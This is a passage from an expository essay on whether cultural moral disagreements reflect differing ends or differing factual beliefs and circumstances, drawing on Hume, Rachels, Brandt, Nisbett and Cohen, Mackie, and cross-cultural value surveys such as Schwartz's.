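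Groups on wheat land were much more likely to use the plough. When the researchers used only the differences in plough use predicted by the land, the estimated effect on women's employment grew from 12 points to about 22. They suggest the simpler comparison understates the effect because advanced societies were more likely both to adopt the plough and to be rich today.

The result for employment is less secure than it looks. Women are about 19 percentage points more likely to be in the labour force in countries where all of people's ancestral farmland suited millet and sorghum than in countries where none of it did. But such land is not significantly linked to whether those ancestors used the plough, so the plough is unlikely to explain the difference. Something else about land suited to these crops must affect women's work, and land suited to wheat may also affect it in ways unrelated to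 the plough. A standard statistical test confirms that the two instruments yield conflicting estimates for employment, though not for firm ownership or seats in parliament.

Other historical evidence also counts against a simple link between ancestral plough use and women's roles today. In the north-eastern United States in the early nineteenth century, women were relatively unproductive on farms, which is partly why many went to work in the new factories. Between 1950 and 1970, labour force participation among American women aged 35 to 44 rose from 25% to 46%, so if women had inherited an attachment to the home from plough-using ancestors, many overcame it within 20 years.

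### What the descendants inherited

A country's laws, industries and childcare could keep women at home even if its people no longer cared whether they stayed there. Alesina and colleagues therefore studied people born in the United States or Europe to immigrant parents. These people share laws and labour markets with their neighbours, but their families come from countries with different histories.

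In the United States, women whose fathers came from plough-using countries were about 4 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force than women whose fathers came from other countries. Where both parents came from the same country, the difference was about 6 points. In Europe, immigrants' children whose parents came from plough-using countries were 7 to 9 points more likely to say that men have more right to scarce jobs. These effects are a third to a half the size of those in the wider comparisons, which suggests that families themselves pass on a good part of the difference.

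Emigrants are not typical of the countries they leave, and some of their children grow up in neighbourhoods that resemble their parents' home town. The European result also shrinks by about half if the researchers don't allow for how rich the parents' country is. Even if the families did pass something on, it could be an end, a belief or a convention.

Alesina and colleagues describe cultural beliefs as rules of thumb, which save people from working out the best thing to do each time. Such a rule is a means. Like the children of Society A who avoid a food, a daughter in Chicago may follow the rule because her parents taught her to and she has never had a reason to examine it. We would expect her to drop it if someone showed her that it no longer served her.

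Some of the attitudes people inherit are beliefs about facts. People in districts with a history of plough use are more likely than others in the same country to agree that men make better political leaders than women. Someone can believe this and still want the same things from a government as everyone else, and seeing a few women do well as prime minister might change their mind.

A convention can also last without anyone valuing it. American wives were about 5 to 7 percentage points less likely to work if their husband's parents came from plough-farming regions. This comparison doesn't control for the wives' own ancestry, so part of the difference may come from how their own parents raised them. But a wife may also have no objection to working and stay at home to avoid an argument with her husband or his mother. Her husband may not object either, and may only assume that his mother would.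 If his mother doesn't object, the wife might apply for a job once all three said what they thought.

To find an inherited end, we would have to ask about a case in which none of these reasons applied. Suppose a woman knows that her children would do just as well if she worked, that her husband and both families would be pleased, and that she would enjoy the job. If she still thinks a mother belongs at home, she values that arrangement for its own sake, and this may be partly because her ancestors took up the plough to grow wheat. We can't identify such a person from answers to the survey question about scarce jobs, because people may also agree with it on the assumption that men have families to feed.

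## Whether cultures disagree about ends or about facts

Almost everyone in Egypt and almost nobody in Iceland agrees that men have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. Someone who thinks that Egyptians and Icelanders share the same ends can still explain this. The argument has three steps:

1. Two cultures judge the same practice differently.
2. They have different factual beliefs about the practice, or they face different circumstances.
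3. If they had the same beliefs and circumstances, they would judge it alike.

If all three are true, the disagreement isn't fundamental. Anthropologists can often establish the first two by observation. The third is a prediction that doesn't follow from the others. A father in Cairo and a father in Reykjavik may disagree about how many women have a husband to support them, look up the figures, and still disagree about who should get the job.

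### Hume's two rivers

An early version of the argument appears in Hume's *A Dialogue* (1751). A traveller called Palamedes describes a distant country whose most admired citizen married his sister, courted a young male student and killed his own child. He and other conspirators also stabbed to death a friend who had once saved his life. When he fell ill he hanged himself, and his countrymen applauded. The narrator says that no civilised people could behave like this. Palamedes replies that he has described the customs of ancient Athens and the murder of Julius Caesar, changing only the names.

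The narrator answers by describing the French as an Athenian might see them. They boast of affairs with their friends' wives, love a king who ruins them, and fight to the death over a joke. They also shut some of their children away in what sound like prisons so that one child can inherit everything. Palamedes concludes that morality rests on fashion, custom and law. The narrator disagrees, and compares moral differences to the courses of the Rhine and the Rhone. The Rhine flows north and the Rhone south, but both rise in the same mountain and gravity moves both. Their directions differ only because the ground slopes differently.

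In Hume's account, an Athenian who left his baby to die would say that he loved it, and that the poverty it would inherit was worse than a death it could neither dread nor feel. The ancients praised the killing of tyrants because they saw no other way to recover their liberty, and they would have changed their minds if someone had proved to them how much harm assassination does. Luxury that might ruin a Swiss encourages industry in a Frenchman. Hume thinks that people everywhere praise a quality only because it is useful or agreeable to the person who has it or to others.

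Hume's examples don't all support the third step. The one about assassination concerns a fact, and the one about luxury concerns circumstances. But Hume says that the French tolerate affairs because they have chosen to give up some of the pleasures of home for those of society, and that both ends are good and hard to reconcile. An Athenian and a Frenchman could agree about all the consequences of mixed company and still want different amounts of it. Similarly, the Athenian father predicts that his child will be poor and judges that poverty is worse than death. A French father might accept the prediction and reject the judgment. Hume's evidence is consistent with cultures having the same ends but weighing them differently.

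Palamedes has one more objection. The Greek philosopher Diogenes endured hardship so that nothing could make him suffer, while the French religious writer Pascal, as Hume tells it, embraced suffering for its own sake. Both men were widely admired in their own time. The narrator replies that religious superstition and philosophical enthusiasm produce "artificial lives", and that we can't predict what people who live them will approve of, just as we can't expect an experiment that works in air to work in a vacuum. This is a large exception, because religion has shaped the values of most of the cultures we might compare.

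### Duncker, Asch and Rachels

The Gestalt psychologist Karl Duncker argued in *Ethical Relativity?* (1939) that people judge an act by its "situational meaning", roughly what they understand the act to be in the situation where it happens. One of his examples is lending money at interest. When most borrowers were poor people who needed the money to live on, charging interest meant profiting from their distress. Once most borrowers were investing the money, interest became a share of the profit. A medieval priest and a modern banker could therefore agree that it is wrong to exploit the needy and still judge interest differently.

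In a 1952 textbook, the psychologist Solomon Asch argued that two cultures that seem to apply different standards to the same act may be applying the same standard to two different acts. Ragsdale (2021), in *Relational Determination in Interpersonal and Intrapsychic Experience*, describes Asch's principle as an expansion of Duncker's critique of relativism.

Many students now learn the argument from *The Elements of Moral Philosophy* (1986), a textbook by the philosopher James Rachels. He used it to show that different customs do not prove different values. He also argued that all societies must share some values, such as caring for the young, because a society without them would not last.

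### Infants and aged parents

Rachels's best-known example is infanticide among the Inuit. The explorer Knud Rasmussen visited the Netsilik Inuit in 1923 and asked about the children of 18 marriages. The women had given birth 96 times, and the families had killed 38 girls. The killings alone don't show that these parents cared little for their children.

Rachels points to their circumstances instead. A mother nursed each child for years and carried it as the family followed the game, so she couldn't manage many babies at once. Men did the hunting and often died young, so a camp that raised every girl might have had too few hunters to feed it. Families also gave babies to couples who could adopt them. These adoptions resemble the substitution test, and they are important evidence because parents who gladly hand over a daughter when someone else can feed her don't want her dead.

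But the anthropologist Milton Freeman argued in 1971 that Netsilik infanticide owed more to husbands' authority in the household than to the food supply. A man who wanted sons, and so would have had a daughter killed even when food was plentiful, had different ends from a man who would have kept her.

Outsiders may also accept everything Rachels says about the Arctic and still disagree with the Inuit. Some people think a parent must never kill a child, even if the whole family will probably starve otherwise. If a Netsilik mother disagreed, her ends had always differed from theirs. They might never have discovered this if food had always been plentiful.

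Explanations of why some groups approve of killing aged parents usually appeal to a belief those groups hold. *Ethical Relativism*, an encyclopedia entry, compares a group that approves of children killing their feeble parents with one that strongly disapproves. The first group may think the act is necessary for the parent's welfare in the afterlife. The entry concludes that this is "not necessarily" a fundamental disagreement and that agreement about the facts might well remove it.

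Visitors to Fiji in the nineteenth century recorded a belief of this kind. Horatio Hale, a linguist with an American naval expedition that reached the islands in 1840, wrote that Fijians expected to enter the next world with whatever powers of body and mind they had when they died. An old man therefore had a reason to die before he became frail, and his son had a reason to help. But Hale gave another motive too. He described Fijians as a nation of warriors who despised physical weakness, and wrote that the old suffered insults they could no longer resist.

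A Fijian son who killed his father only because of the belief about the afterlife wanted him to be strong and happy, as a son in Boston might, but a son who despised weakness might have killed his father even without the belief. The custom ended as Fijians became Christians, but missionaries both taught a different afterlife and condemned the killings, so we can't tell which changed people's minds.

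### Not eating cattle

Rachels imagines a poor society whose people won't eat cows because they believe that human souls pass into animals after death, so a cow might be somebody's grandmother. Nobody in a rich country wants to eat a grandmother either, so the two societies disagree only about whether human souls pass into animals.

Belief in reincarnation is a poor explanation of why many Hindus in India avoid beef, although the example works as an imaginary case. In a survey of about 30,000 Indians that the Pew Research Center published in 2021, 72% of Hindus said that someone who eats beef cannot be a Hindu, but only 40% believed in reincarnation. So at least 32% held the view about beef without believing in reincarnation. Belief in reincarnation would also be a reason to spare goats and chickens, which many Hindus who refuse beef eat.

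The anthropologist Marvin Harris argued in the 1960s that the Hindu ban on beef protected animals that Indian farmers needed for ploughing, milk and dung. This may help explain why the custom lasted, but it doesn't explain why a retired clerk in Mumbai who has never owned an ox still refuses beef. If he would refuse it even from a cow that had died of old age, and even if nobody would ever know, he probably values abstaining for its own sake. Pew's figures don't show how many people are like him, because Pew asked who counts as a Hindu, not whether eating beef is wrong.

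### Footbinding and genital cutting

Sometimes even the first step of the argument fails, because people follow customs they don't approve of. In *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996), the political scientist Gerry Mackie argued that this happened with footbinding and with infibulation, a severe form of female genital cutting. He thought both practices began in highly unequal empires, where powerful men with many wives wanted to be sure their children were their own. Families who hoped to marry their daughters to such men offered proof of chastity, and poorer families copied them. Eventually a girl without bound feet could hardly find a husband, so even parents who hated the custom had to follow it.

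Suppose a family values a daughter's marriage at 100 and the pain of having her feet bound at −40. If she can marry only with bound feet, binding them is worth 60 and leaving them unbound is worth 0. If no suitor cares about her feet, leaving them unbound is worth 100 and binding them is still worth 60. If a girl with unbound feet has a probability q of marrying, the family should stop binding once q is above 0.6. Two districts where parents have the same ends can therefore have opposite customs, and neither will change unless many families change together.

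Chinese reformers and foreign missionaries did this by founding associations whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. In Tinghsien, a rural district south of Beijing, footbinding fell from 99% in 1889 to zero in 1919, according to figures Mackie cites. An end that people had held for centuries would be unlikely to disappear so fast.

Mackie may be wrong about marriage, though. In *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017), Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates draw on interviews with nearly 1,800 elderly women to argue that mothers bound girls' feet to keep them sitting at work such as spinning. Factory-made cloth then destroyed the value of that work. If they are right, a new technology ended footbinding by making a means useless, as we would expect if technology changes only the means.

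For genital cutting, we have surveys of what women think. UNICEF's *Female Genital Mutilation/Cutting* (2013) gives these figures for women aged 15 to 49, with support measured among those who had heard of the practice:

| Country | Have undergone cutting | Want it to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Burkina Faso | 76% | 9% |
| Egypt | 91% | 54% |
| Mali | 89% | 73% |

A convention that few people want would explain the practice well in Burkina Faso but much less well in Mali, where most women say they want it to continue. Some of them may think that their religion requires it or that a daughter would suffer without it, and both beliefs could be mistaken. Others may value what they take the practice to stand for, such as chastity.

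Efferson and colleagues tested the convention account of female genital cutting in Sudan in 2015. If families cut their daughters only because others do, nearly every family in a community should do it, or nearly none. Instead, the rate varied gradually across 45 communities, and in many of them families who cut their daughters lived beside families who didn't. This suggests that the families were acting at least partly on their own views.

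### Birds on strings

The philosopher Richard Brandt thought that most ethnographies included too little about people's factual beliefs to settle the question, so he did his own fieldwork among the Hopi of the American Southwest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* describes the most striking result in his *Hopi Ethics* (1954). Hopi children caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that the birds seldom lived long. One man told Brandt, "Sometimes they get tired and die. Nobody objects to this."

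Brandt expected many white Americans to object, and he looked for a factual belief that would explain the difference. The Hopi he spoke to didn't think that animals were incapable of pain or that a bird that suffered would be rewarded in an afterlife. He concluded that groups sometimes judge a thing differently even when they have identical beliefs about it.

Brandt's conclusion depends on his not having found a factual disagreement that explains the difference, and he may have missed one. People can also know the same fact more or less vividly. A Hopi father who had watched many animals die might agree that a bird feels pain without picturing it as vividly as a reader in Philadelphia would. And white Americans in the 1950s shot birds for sport, so they too accepted some animal pain for the sake of fun. Perhaps the two groups had the same ends and differed only in how much pain they would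 accept, but that would still be a difference in priority that Brandt couldn't trace to any fact.

The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams doubts that an outsider can establish even this much. In *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997), she uses Duncker's idea to argue against Brandt. If words and actions get their meaning from their culture, an American can't be sure that he and the Hopi are judging the same thing when they talk about a child playing with a bird.

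The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that careful observation and interviews can justify some confidence, and that if they can't, ethnography can't show that cultures agree either. This seems right. Someone who doubts whether Brandt understood the Hopi should also doubt whether Hale understood the Fijians. Some beliefs are also easier to identify than others. An interviewer can probably find out whether people think a bird feels pain, even if "cruel" has no exact translation.

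### Honour in the American South

Groups that share a language and a country should be easier to compare, so John Doris and Alexandra Plakias (2008) turned to research on white Americans by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen. In *Culture of Honor* (1996), Nisbett and Cohen argued that southerners are more likely than northerners to think an insult justifies violence. They traced this difference to settlers from remote parts of Britain who had lived by herding. Herds are much easier to steal than land, and where no police would help, a herder needed a reputation for retaliating.

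Nisbett and Cohen sent hundreds of employers letters from a fictional job applicant, a hardworking 27-year-old man from Michigan. In one version he confessed to manslaughter. He had fought a man who announced in a bar that he was sleeping with the applicant's fiancée, laughed at him and invited him outside, and the man had died. In the other version the applicant had stolen a car because his family needed money. In the 112 replies the researchers assessed, southern employers were significantly more sympathetic than northern ones to the killer, but not to the thief. One southerner called the death "an unfortunate incident that shouldn't be held against you", and no northern reply was as warm.

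The comparison with the thief shows that southern employers weren't simply kinder to everyone with a criminal record. Another experiment measured hormones in white male students at the University of Michigan. A man working for the experimenters bumped into some of the students in a corridor and swore at them. Cortisol, a hormone associated with stress, rose by roughly 80% in southerners who were insulted and by about 40% in southerners who weren't. In northerners the insult made little difference. This shows that southerners reacted more strongly, but not that they approved of violence, since a man can be furious at an insult and still think it wrong to hit anyone.

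Doris and Plakias found no plausible factual disagreement that would explain the employers' replies. Northerners and southerners would presumably agree about what happened in the bar and that it was humiliating. The old circumstances have gone too, since herding has almost disappeared from the South and the police now come when people call them.

They may have overlooked that a man who ignores an insult in a southern town may lose the respect of his friends, who expect him to respond. He would then have good reason to follow a custom he might dislike, as Chinese families did before the associations. To rule this out, we would have to ask southerners about a man whose response nobody will ever hear about. The letters come fairly close, since the applicant lived in Michigan, where walking away would probably have lost him less respect.

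Other critics doubt that the disagreement is deep enough. Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser think northerners and southerners both disapprove of such violence and differ only in how strongly. They prefer a study of rural Mayan people in Chiapas, who judged causing harm by acting to be no worse than allowing the same harm by doing nothing. Mayan people in a nearby city, like Western internet users, thought causing it was worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) adds that we don't know whether southerners would keep their view of honour if they thought about their values systematically.

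### When beliefs follow values

The argument assumes that people first form beliefs and then draw moral conclusions from them, but it can happen the other way round. A slave owner might believe that the people he owns couldn't look after themselves because he wants to go on owning them. If he meets a prosperous free family, he may say instead that slavery is needed to keep the peace, and if that proves false he may think of a third reason. He disagrees with an abolitionist about many facts, but correcting his beliefs one by one won't make the two agree about slavery.

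Some beliefs also aren't purely factual. Whether a cow can feel fear is a factual question, but "this cow is sacred" seems both to describe the animal and to imply how people should treat it. The words "insult" and "cruel" similarly mix description and evaluation. If the meaning of an act includes whether it is cruel or sacred, people who agree about its meaning will agree about its value, and the third step of Duncker's argument becomes true by definition. The argument can show something interesting about cultures only if we can separate the descriptive part of such words from the rest, and often nobody knows how.

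Agreement can be as misleading as disagreement. Suppose two countries deny women the vote, and men in both believe women can't understand politics. When they learn that this is false, the first country gives women the vote, but the second still refuses because most men there think husbands should rule. Their shared mistake had hidden a difference in their ends, just as two of the societies in the earlier example avoided the same food until a new way of cooking made it safe. So if every culture knew all the facts, some disagreements would disappear and others would come to light.

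### Differences between neighbours

In *Fundamental Value Differences Are Not That Fundamental*, a 2018 essay on his blog Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander argues that people are far too quick to see a clash of ultimate values. His most provocative example is the hijackers of September 11, 2001, who he says may have had no values he doesn't share. If he had believed that their form of Islam was literally true, that the West was destroying it, and that a spectacular attack would start a worldwide uprising, he too might have been ready to die for the cause.

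He doesn't claim to know that the hijackers were like this, and he allows that they may have put no value on American lives. His argument also requires them to believe that promises of nonviolence don't work, which he calls only "sort of a factual belief".

Alexander's more persuasive argument is that people don't consistently follow the principles they state. Some Americans say that foreigners matter as much as their fellow citizens, and others say that a government should help only its own people. Yet hardly anyone in the first group wants to move most of the money for poor Americans' health care to clinics in Africa, and some in the second group were glad to help Japan after the 2011 tsunami. Alexander thinks that nearly everyone feels some pull in both directions and then adopts a principle that fits only some of their feelings. He adds that many liberals and conservatives changed their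 minds about immigration within about ten years because the change suited their party.

If he is right, surveys exaggerate how much cultures differ in their ends, because people report their principles and leave out the feelings that conflict with them. But he admits that a difference in degree is still a difference. If most people in one country would give up a tenth of their income to help strangers abroad, and most people in another would give up a thousandth, the two countries want different things even if everyone feels the same conflicting motives.

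Alexander does think some disagreements are fundamental. He and a former girlfriend agreed about almost everything in politics, but she thought it was good to create additional happy people and he didn't. They argued about it perhaps a dozen times and came no closer to agreeing. He concludes that fundamental differences don't necessarily line up with political tribes, so a person may share more ultimate values with an enemy than with a partner. A follow-up, *Value Differences As Differently Crystallized Metaphysical Heuristics*, takes up his readers' suggestion that people need rough rules for questions too complicated to work out, such as whom to punish, and that their values differ because they use different rules.

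### What a fundamental disagreement would show

Many philosophers have cared about these cases because they bear on moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. J. L. Mackie, who rejected realism, argued in 1977 that moral codes vary so much because they reflect different ways of life. He thought people approve of monogamy because they live in monogamous societies, not because they have discovered that monogamy is right.

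As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this explanation is compatible with realism. Monogamy could be right even if people approve of it only out of habit. Inferring from disagreement that there are no moral truths requires another premise, such as that people in favourable conditions would agree about any such truths. If northerners and southerners would disagree about honour even in those conditions, the premise implies that there is no truth about honour.

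Some realists accept the premise and try to show that very few disagreements are fundamental, so the claim about cultures is useful to them. Others can reject the premise and say that either the southerner or the northerner would remain wrong forever. That position is consistent, but the realist Russ Shafer-Landau thinks that a realism whose truths nobody could discover would have "about zero appeal". A realist can also say that only some questions about honour have correct answers. Enoch defends a strong form of realism in *How Is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism* and says he is surprised that so many people think disagreement undermines it.

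A fundamental disagreement might still make people less sure of themselves. The philosopher Sarah McGrath argues that you don't know something if another person denies it and you have no more reason to think they are mistaken than that you are. On this view, a northerner and a southerner who are equally informed and thoughtful may both have to admit they don't know when a man may fight over an insult, even if there is a correct answer. But the argument applies only where people disagree, and almost nobody denies that pain is bad.

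If cultures shared all their ends, that wouldn't prove realism either. Sauer (2019), in *The Argument from Agreement*, even claims that if realism were true we should expect a lot of disagreement, so the lack of it counts against realism. Agreement can also have causes unrelated to moral truth, as Rachels's own explanation of why every society cares for its young implies.

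## Surveys and experiments on shared values and differing beliefs

Rachels, Brandt and Nisbett each drew conclusions from one or two groups at a time. Other researchers have compared dozens of societies, or changed what people believe about an act to see whether they judge it differently.

### Rokeach's two lists

The American psychologist Milton Rokeach developed a survey in which people rank 18 "terminal" values by importance, including freedom, salvation, family security and a comfortable life. They then rank 18 "instrumental" values, including honesty, ambition, cleanliness and obedience.

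These "instrumental values" are not means in the sense used so far. Hollen's thesis *The Stability of Values and Value Systems* (1967), which Rokeach supervised, defines a terminal value as an end state worth attaining and an instrumental value as an ideal way to behave. Car keys could never be on the instrumental list, because owning keys is not a way of behaving. People can value honesty for its own sake, although it is on the instrumental list, and a painter might want a comfortable life, which is on the terminal list, only so that he can paint.

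Rokeach expected good conduct to serve the end states. But he recognised that people can treat any terminal value as a means to another, so we can't use his lists to tell which of a person's values are ends.

Ranking forces people to choose between values, as they often have to in life. However, two people could produce the same ranking even if one of them cared very little about anything on it. People's rankings are also unstable. When Hollen had psychology students at Michigan State University rank both lists twice, seven weeks apart, they mostly kept the same values at the top and bottom but moved those in the middle. Adding a short definition to each value made the rankings less stable. Hollen concluded that the lists were good enough for comparing groups, but not for studying how individuals' values correlate with other things.

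### Schwartz's ten values

Shalom Schwartz had people rate 56 values instead of ranking them, on a scale from −1 (opposed to their values) to 7 (of supreme importance). In *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, Schwartz (1994) reports results from 25,863 people, mostly schoolteachers and university students, in 44 countries.

Schwartz studied which value ratings go together. If people who care about an exciting life also tend to care about a varied life, and care less about accepting their lot, then the first two values probably express the same goal. For each sample, he used a statistical method to map the 56 values, with similar values close together, and checked whether the map divided into the ten regions his theory predicted.

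All ten regions were separate in only 29% of the 97 samples, usually because two neighbouring regions, such as tradition and conformity, had merged. If we allow for this, all ten appeared in 84% of samples. In nearly all of them, values that favour independence and novelty lay opposite those that favour order and custom, and concern for others lay opposite the pursuit of success and power. Researchers in some countries added local values that they thought were missing, but nearly all of these fell into an existing region, as chastity did into tradition.

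Schwartz wrote 30 of his values as nouns, like Rokeach's terminal values, and 26 as adjectives, like Rokeach's instrumental ones. If people thought of these as two different classes, the nouns and adjectives should have separated on the map, but they didn't. Schwartz and Wolfgang Bilsky had reported in *Toward a Theory of the Universal Content and Structure of Values* (1990) that the two classes did separate in every sample they studied. Schwartz later suspected that the separation came from giving people one list after the other, because they may use the rating scale differently on the second list. In the newer survey, people first picked the most and least important values on each list, which gave them fixed points for rating the rest.

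Schwartz also cites a study in which 166 Israeli teachers rated 16 values, each phrased as both a noun and an adjective. Their ratings were almost the same for both forms. Schwartz therefore dropped Rokeach's distinction and defined values simply as goals.

The wording never captured the difference between ends and means, so this doesn't show that people don't distinguish them. A shopkeeper who is honest to keep his customers and a traveller who is honest for its own sake could both rate honesty a 6, however it was phrased.

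### How similar the priorities are

Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, looked for similarities between countries, after years in which researchers had mostly looked for differences. They used representative or nearly representative samples from 13 countries, along with about 14,000 teachers from 56 countries and about 19,000 students from 54. This is how the ten values ranked on average:

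| Value | What people who hold it want | National samples | Teachers | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to them | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | 2= | 2 | 2 |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | 2= | 3 | 3 |
| Security | Safety and stability | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Conformity | Not to upset others or break norms | 5 | 5 | 6 |
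| Achievement | Success by their society's standards | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Stimulation | Excitement and novelty | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Tradition | To keep the customs of their culture or religion | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Power | Status and control over others | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Most individual countries were close to these averages. The mean correlation between a country's ratings and the average of the other countries was about 0.9 in all three sets of samples. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose and fell exactly in line, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated.

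The main exception was Africa, where teachers and students in the black African samples rated conformity above everything else and gave unusually little importance to self-direction. Students in Fiji and the Philippines did the same. Across the African student samples, the mean correlation with the worldwide average was only 0.73. Some of these answers were unreliable, perhaps because scoring abstract words on a nine-point scale was unfamiliar, but the same order appeared in all the black African samples.

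Schwartz and Bardi suggest that most societies agree on values because every group needs its members to cooperate, work and get some satisfaction from life, so parents and teachers everywhere encourage the values that help meet these needs. Even if that is how these values spread, people may still hold them for their own sake.

Two groups' ratings of values can also correlate highly and still differ in important ways. Teachers' and students' average ratings correlated at 0.93, and both groups put benevolence first and power last, but they differed significantly on eight of the ten values. Teachers cared more about tradition and security, and students more about pleasure and excitement. A school where students made the rules would probably be quite different.

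### Differences within countries

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, asked how much people within a country agree about values. They analysed three datasets collected with different questionnaires, the largest covering 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement between countries, and concluded that culture does not determine people's values in any strong sense. Only conformity seemed to be a value that people within a culture share and that sets them apart from others.

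*Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018) cites Fischer and Schwartz's finding that a person's country explains on average only 2% to 12% of the variation in individuals' values. Suppose country explains 6% of the variation in how much people value obedience, and the ratings follow a bell curve. If we picked one person at random from a country whose average is a typical distance above the world average, and another from a country equally far below it, the first person would value obedience more about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if the two countries had the same average.

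Suppose both countries vote on stricter discipline in schools, and everyone who values obedience more than the world average votes yes. The proposal would get about 60% of the vote in one country and 40% in the other, so small differences between individuals can lead to opposite laws. Countries' averages can also move apart while most variation remains within countries, as may have happened in the World Values Survey.

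*Progressing Discourse From "How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?"* (2025) used data on 243 variables from 147,260 people in 88 countries. Religious values, sexuality, social trust and cooperation, and beliefs about outsiders varied substantially between cultures, but economic values did not. Beliefs about outsiders and many religious convictions are partly beliefs about facts, so cultures can differ in these areas without differing in ends.

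### The same word for different acts

People who give equality the same importance can mean different things by it. Hanel and colleagues cite research showing that people in Turkey value equality as much as people in other European countries, but support gender equality less. In most of those countries, people who valued equality more also tended to support gender equality more, but in Turkey they were slightly less likely to support it.

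Hanel and colleagues asked 630 people in Brazil, India and Britain, mostly students, to each describe situations in which four values, out of a set of 23, were important. Of those who wrote about protecting the environment, 62% of the Brazilians and 3% of the Indians mentioned putting rubbish in a bin. Of those who wrote about creativity, 57% of the British and 6% of the Indians mentioned art. Brazilians often described wealth as having a good family life.

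Most examples were less distinctive than these, and people in the same country often thought of different ones. Only about 35 people in each country wrote about any given value. The Indian participants answered in English, and the researchers often found their answers hard to interpret.

In a second study, 427 Brazilian and 250 British students read examples of behaviour and chose the value each one promoted. The Brazilians matched 94 of 138 examples to the value the researchers expected, and the British 110 of 137. So people usually recognised an example even when it came from the other country. But 83% of the British thought that living your own life and not following the crowd promoted freedom, while 84% of the Brazilians thought it promoted self-discipline.

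A Brazilian who litters less and a Briton who flies less could both be trying to protect the environment. If each would accept the other's method once they knew how much good it did, they differ only about means. The Turkish example is harder. A father might support equality but think his daughter will be happier if her husband makes the decisions. If he would change his mind on learning that she wouldn't be happier, he disagrees with a feminist about a fact. If he thinks husbands should make the decisions whether or not their wives are happier that way, he and the feminist disagree about something more basic, although both would rate equality highly.

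Agreement on abstract words is evidence against the idea that cultures have nothing in common. Societies that saw no value in kindness or safety would be unlikely to rate benevolence and security so highly. Schwartz and Bardi also cite studies linking the ratings to behavior, including how people vote, what they buy and what they choose to study. But we can't tell from the ratings whose welfare people care about, how much of one value they would give up for another, or whether they want either for its own sake. "Benevolence" is nearly as broad as "living well", so people can agree about it more easily than about any particular act of kindness.

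### Cooperation in 60 societies

Anthropologists' descriptions of particular acts avoid some of these problems. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) tested the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that seven kinds of behaviour will be considered good everywhere: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting other people's property.

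Curry and colleagues searched ethnographies of 60 societies, chosen to represent the world's regions and to be as independent of each other as possible. They read 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms, and recorded whether each one described any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. They found 962 such judgments, of which 961 were positive. The exception came from Chuuk, a Pacific island group, where an anthropologist reported that people admired someone who stole openly because it showed he wasn't intimidated by others. But seven other paragraphs about Chuuk described respect for property as good.

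A third reader who didn't know the theory's predictions checked 1,426 of the paragraphs. The readers agreed fairly well about property but poorly about fairness, because the third reader had counted ordinary sharing as fairness, as well as the division of disputed things. They discussed such cases until they agreed. They had at first sometimes disagreed about whether a paragraph contained a moral judgment, but never about whether the judgment was positive or negative.

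The rules for recording judgments make this result less surprising. A mention of "property rights" or "family loyalty" counted as approval, although an ethnographer may have chosen those words. The examples for property included not stealing "from your group at least", so a society that praised raiding its neighbours could still count as one that respected property. On average, the researchers found evidence for only 4.4 of the seven behaviours in each society. The missing evidence doesn't show disapproval, but it means nobody has confirmed all seven in all 60 societies. In 2024 Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry used a computer to count words in accounts of 196 more societies and again found signs of most of the seven in most places. But counting words like "brave" isn't a reliable way to find out whether people approve of bravery.

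Societies can also agree that all seven cooperative behaviors are good and disagree about which comes first. Curry and colleagues found nine passages that described conflicts between helping one's family and helping one's group. Suppose a man's brother has stolen grain from the village store. People in one society might think he ought to hide his brother, while people in another think he ought to report him. Both societies value family and group, so both would fit the theory, but they may rank the two outcomes differently even when they agree about everything that will happen to the brother and the village.

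### Changing the assumed facts

If a disagreement comes from different beliefs about the facts, people should change their judgment when they suppose different facts. The psychologist Cecilia Wainryb tested this in a 1991 study of children, adolescents and young adults. For example, she asked them about a father who spanks his son for misbehaving. People who thought this was acceptable tended to believe that spanking teaches children to behave. When Wainryb asked them to suppose that it didn't, they tended to change their judgment. People were much less willing to change their judgment about hurting someone when the act had no such justification.

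Many parents who disagree about spanking may therefore share the goal of raising a well-behaved child who isn't hurt unnecessarily. But people can suppose something in an interview without believing it. A father who says he would stop spanking if it didn't work may still reject every study that finds it doesn't. The study's participants had also grown up in similar surroundings, so their willingness to reconsider spanking is weak evidence about disagreements between distant cultures.

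### Bhubaneswar and Chicago

In a study published in 1987, the anthropologist Richard Shweder, with Manamohan Mahapatra and Joan Miller, compared more distant cultures. They conducted about 600 interviews with children and adults in Bhubaneswar, a temple town in eastern India, and in the Hyde Park area of Chicago. They described 39 acts and asked whether each was wrong, how serious it was, and whether it would be acceptable if most people in a society wanted it.

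Indians and Americans agreed that it was wrong to kick a sleeping dog or to break a promise to a child. But many Indians thought it acceptable for a husband to beat his wife for repeatedly going to the cinema without telling him, while Americans condemned the beating. Brahmans, members of the highest-ranking Hindu caste group, thought it was very wrong for an eldest son to have a haircut and eat chicken the day after his father's death, or for a widow to eat fish regularly. Americans saw nothing wrong with either.

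Shweder and colleagues also found that the Indians regarded few of their rules as mere conventions. Americans often thought another society could reasonably have different rules about food and clothing, whereas people in Bhubaneswar usually thought such rules were part of a moral order that no majority could change.

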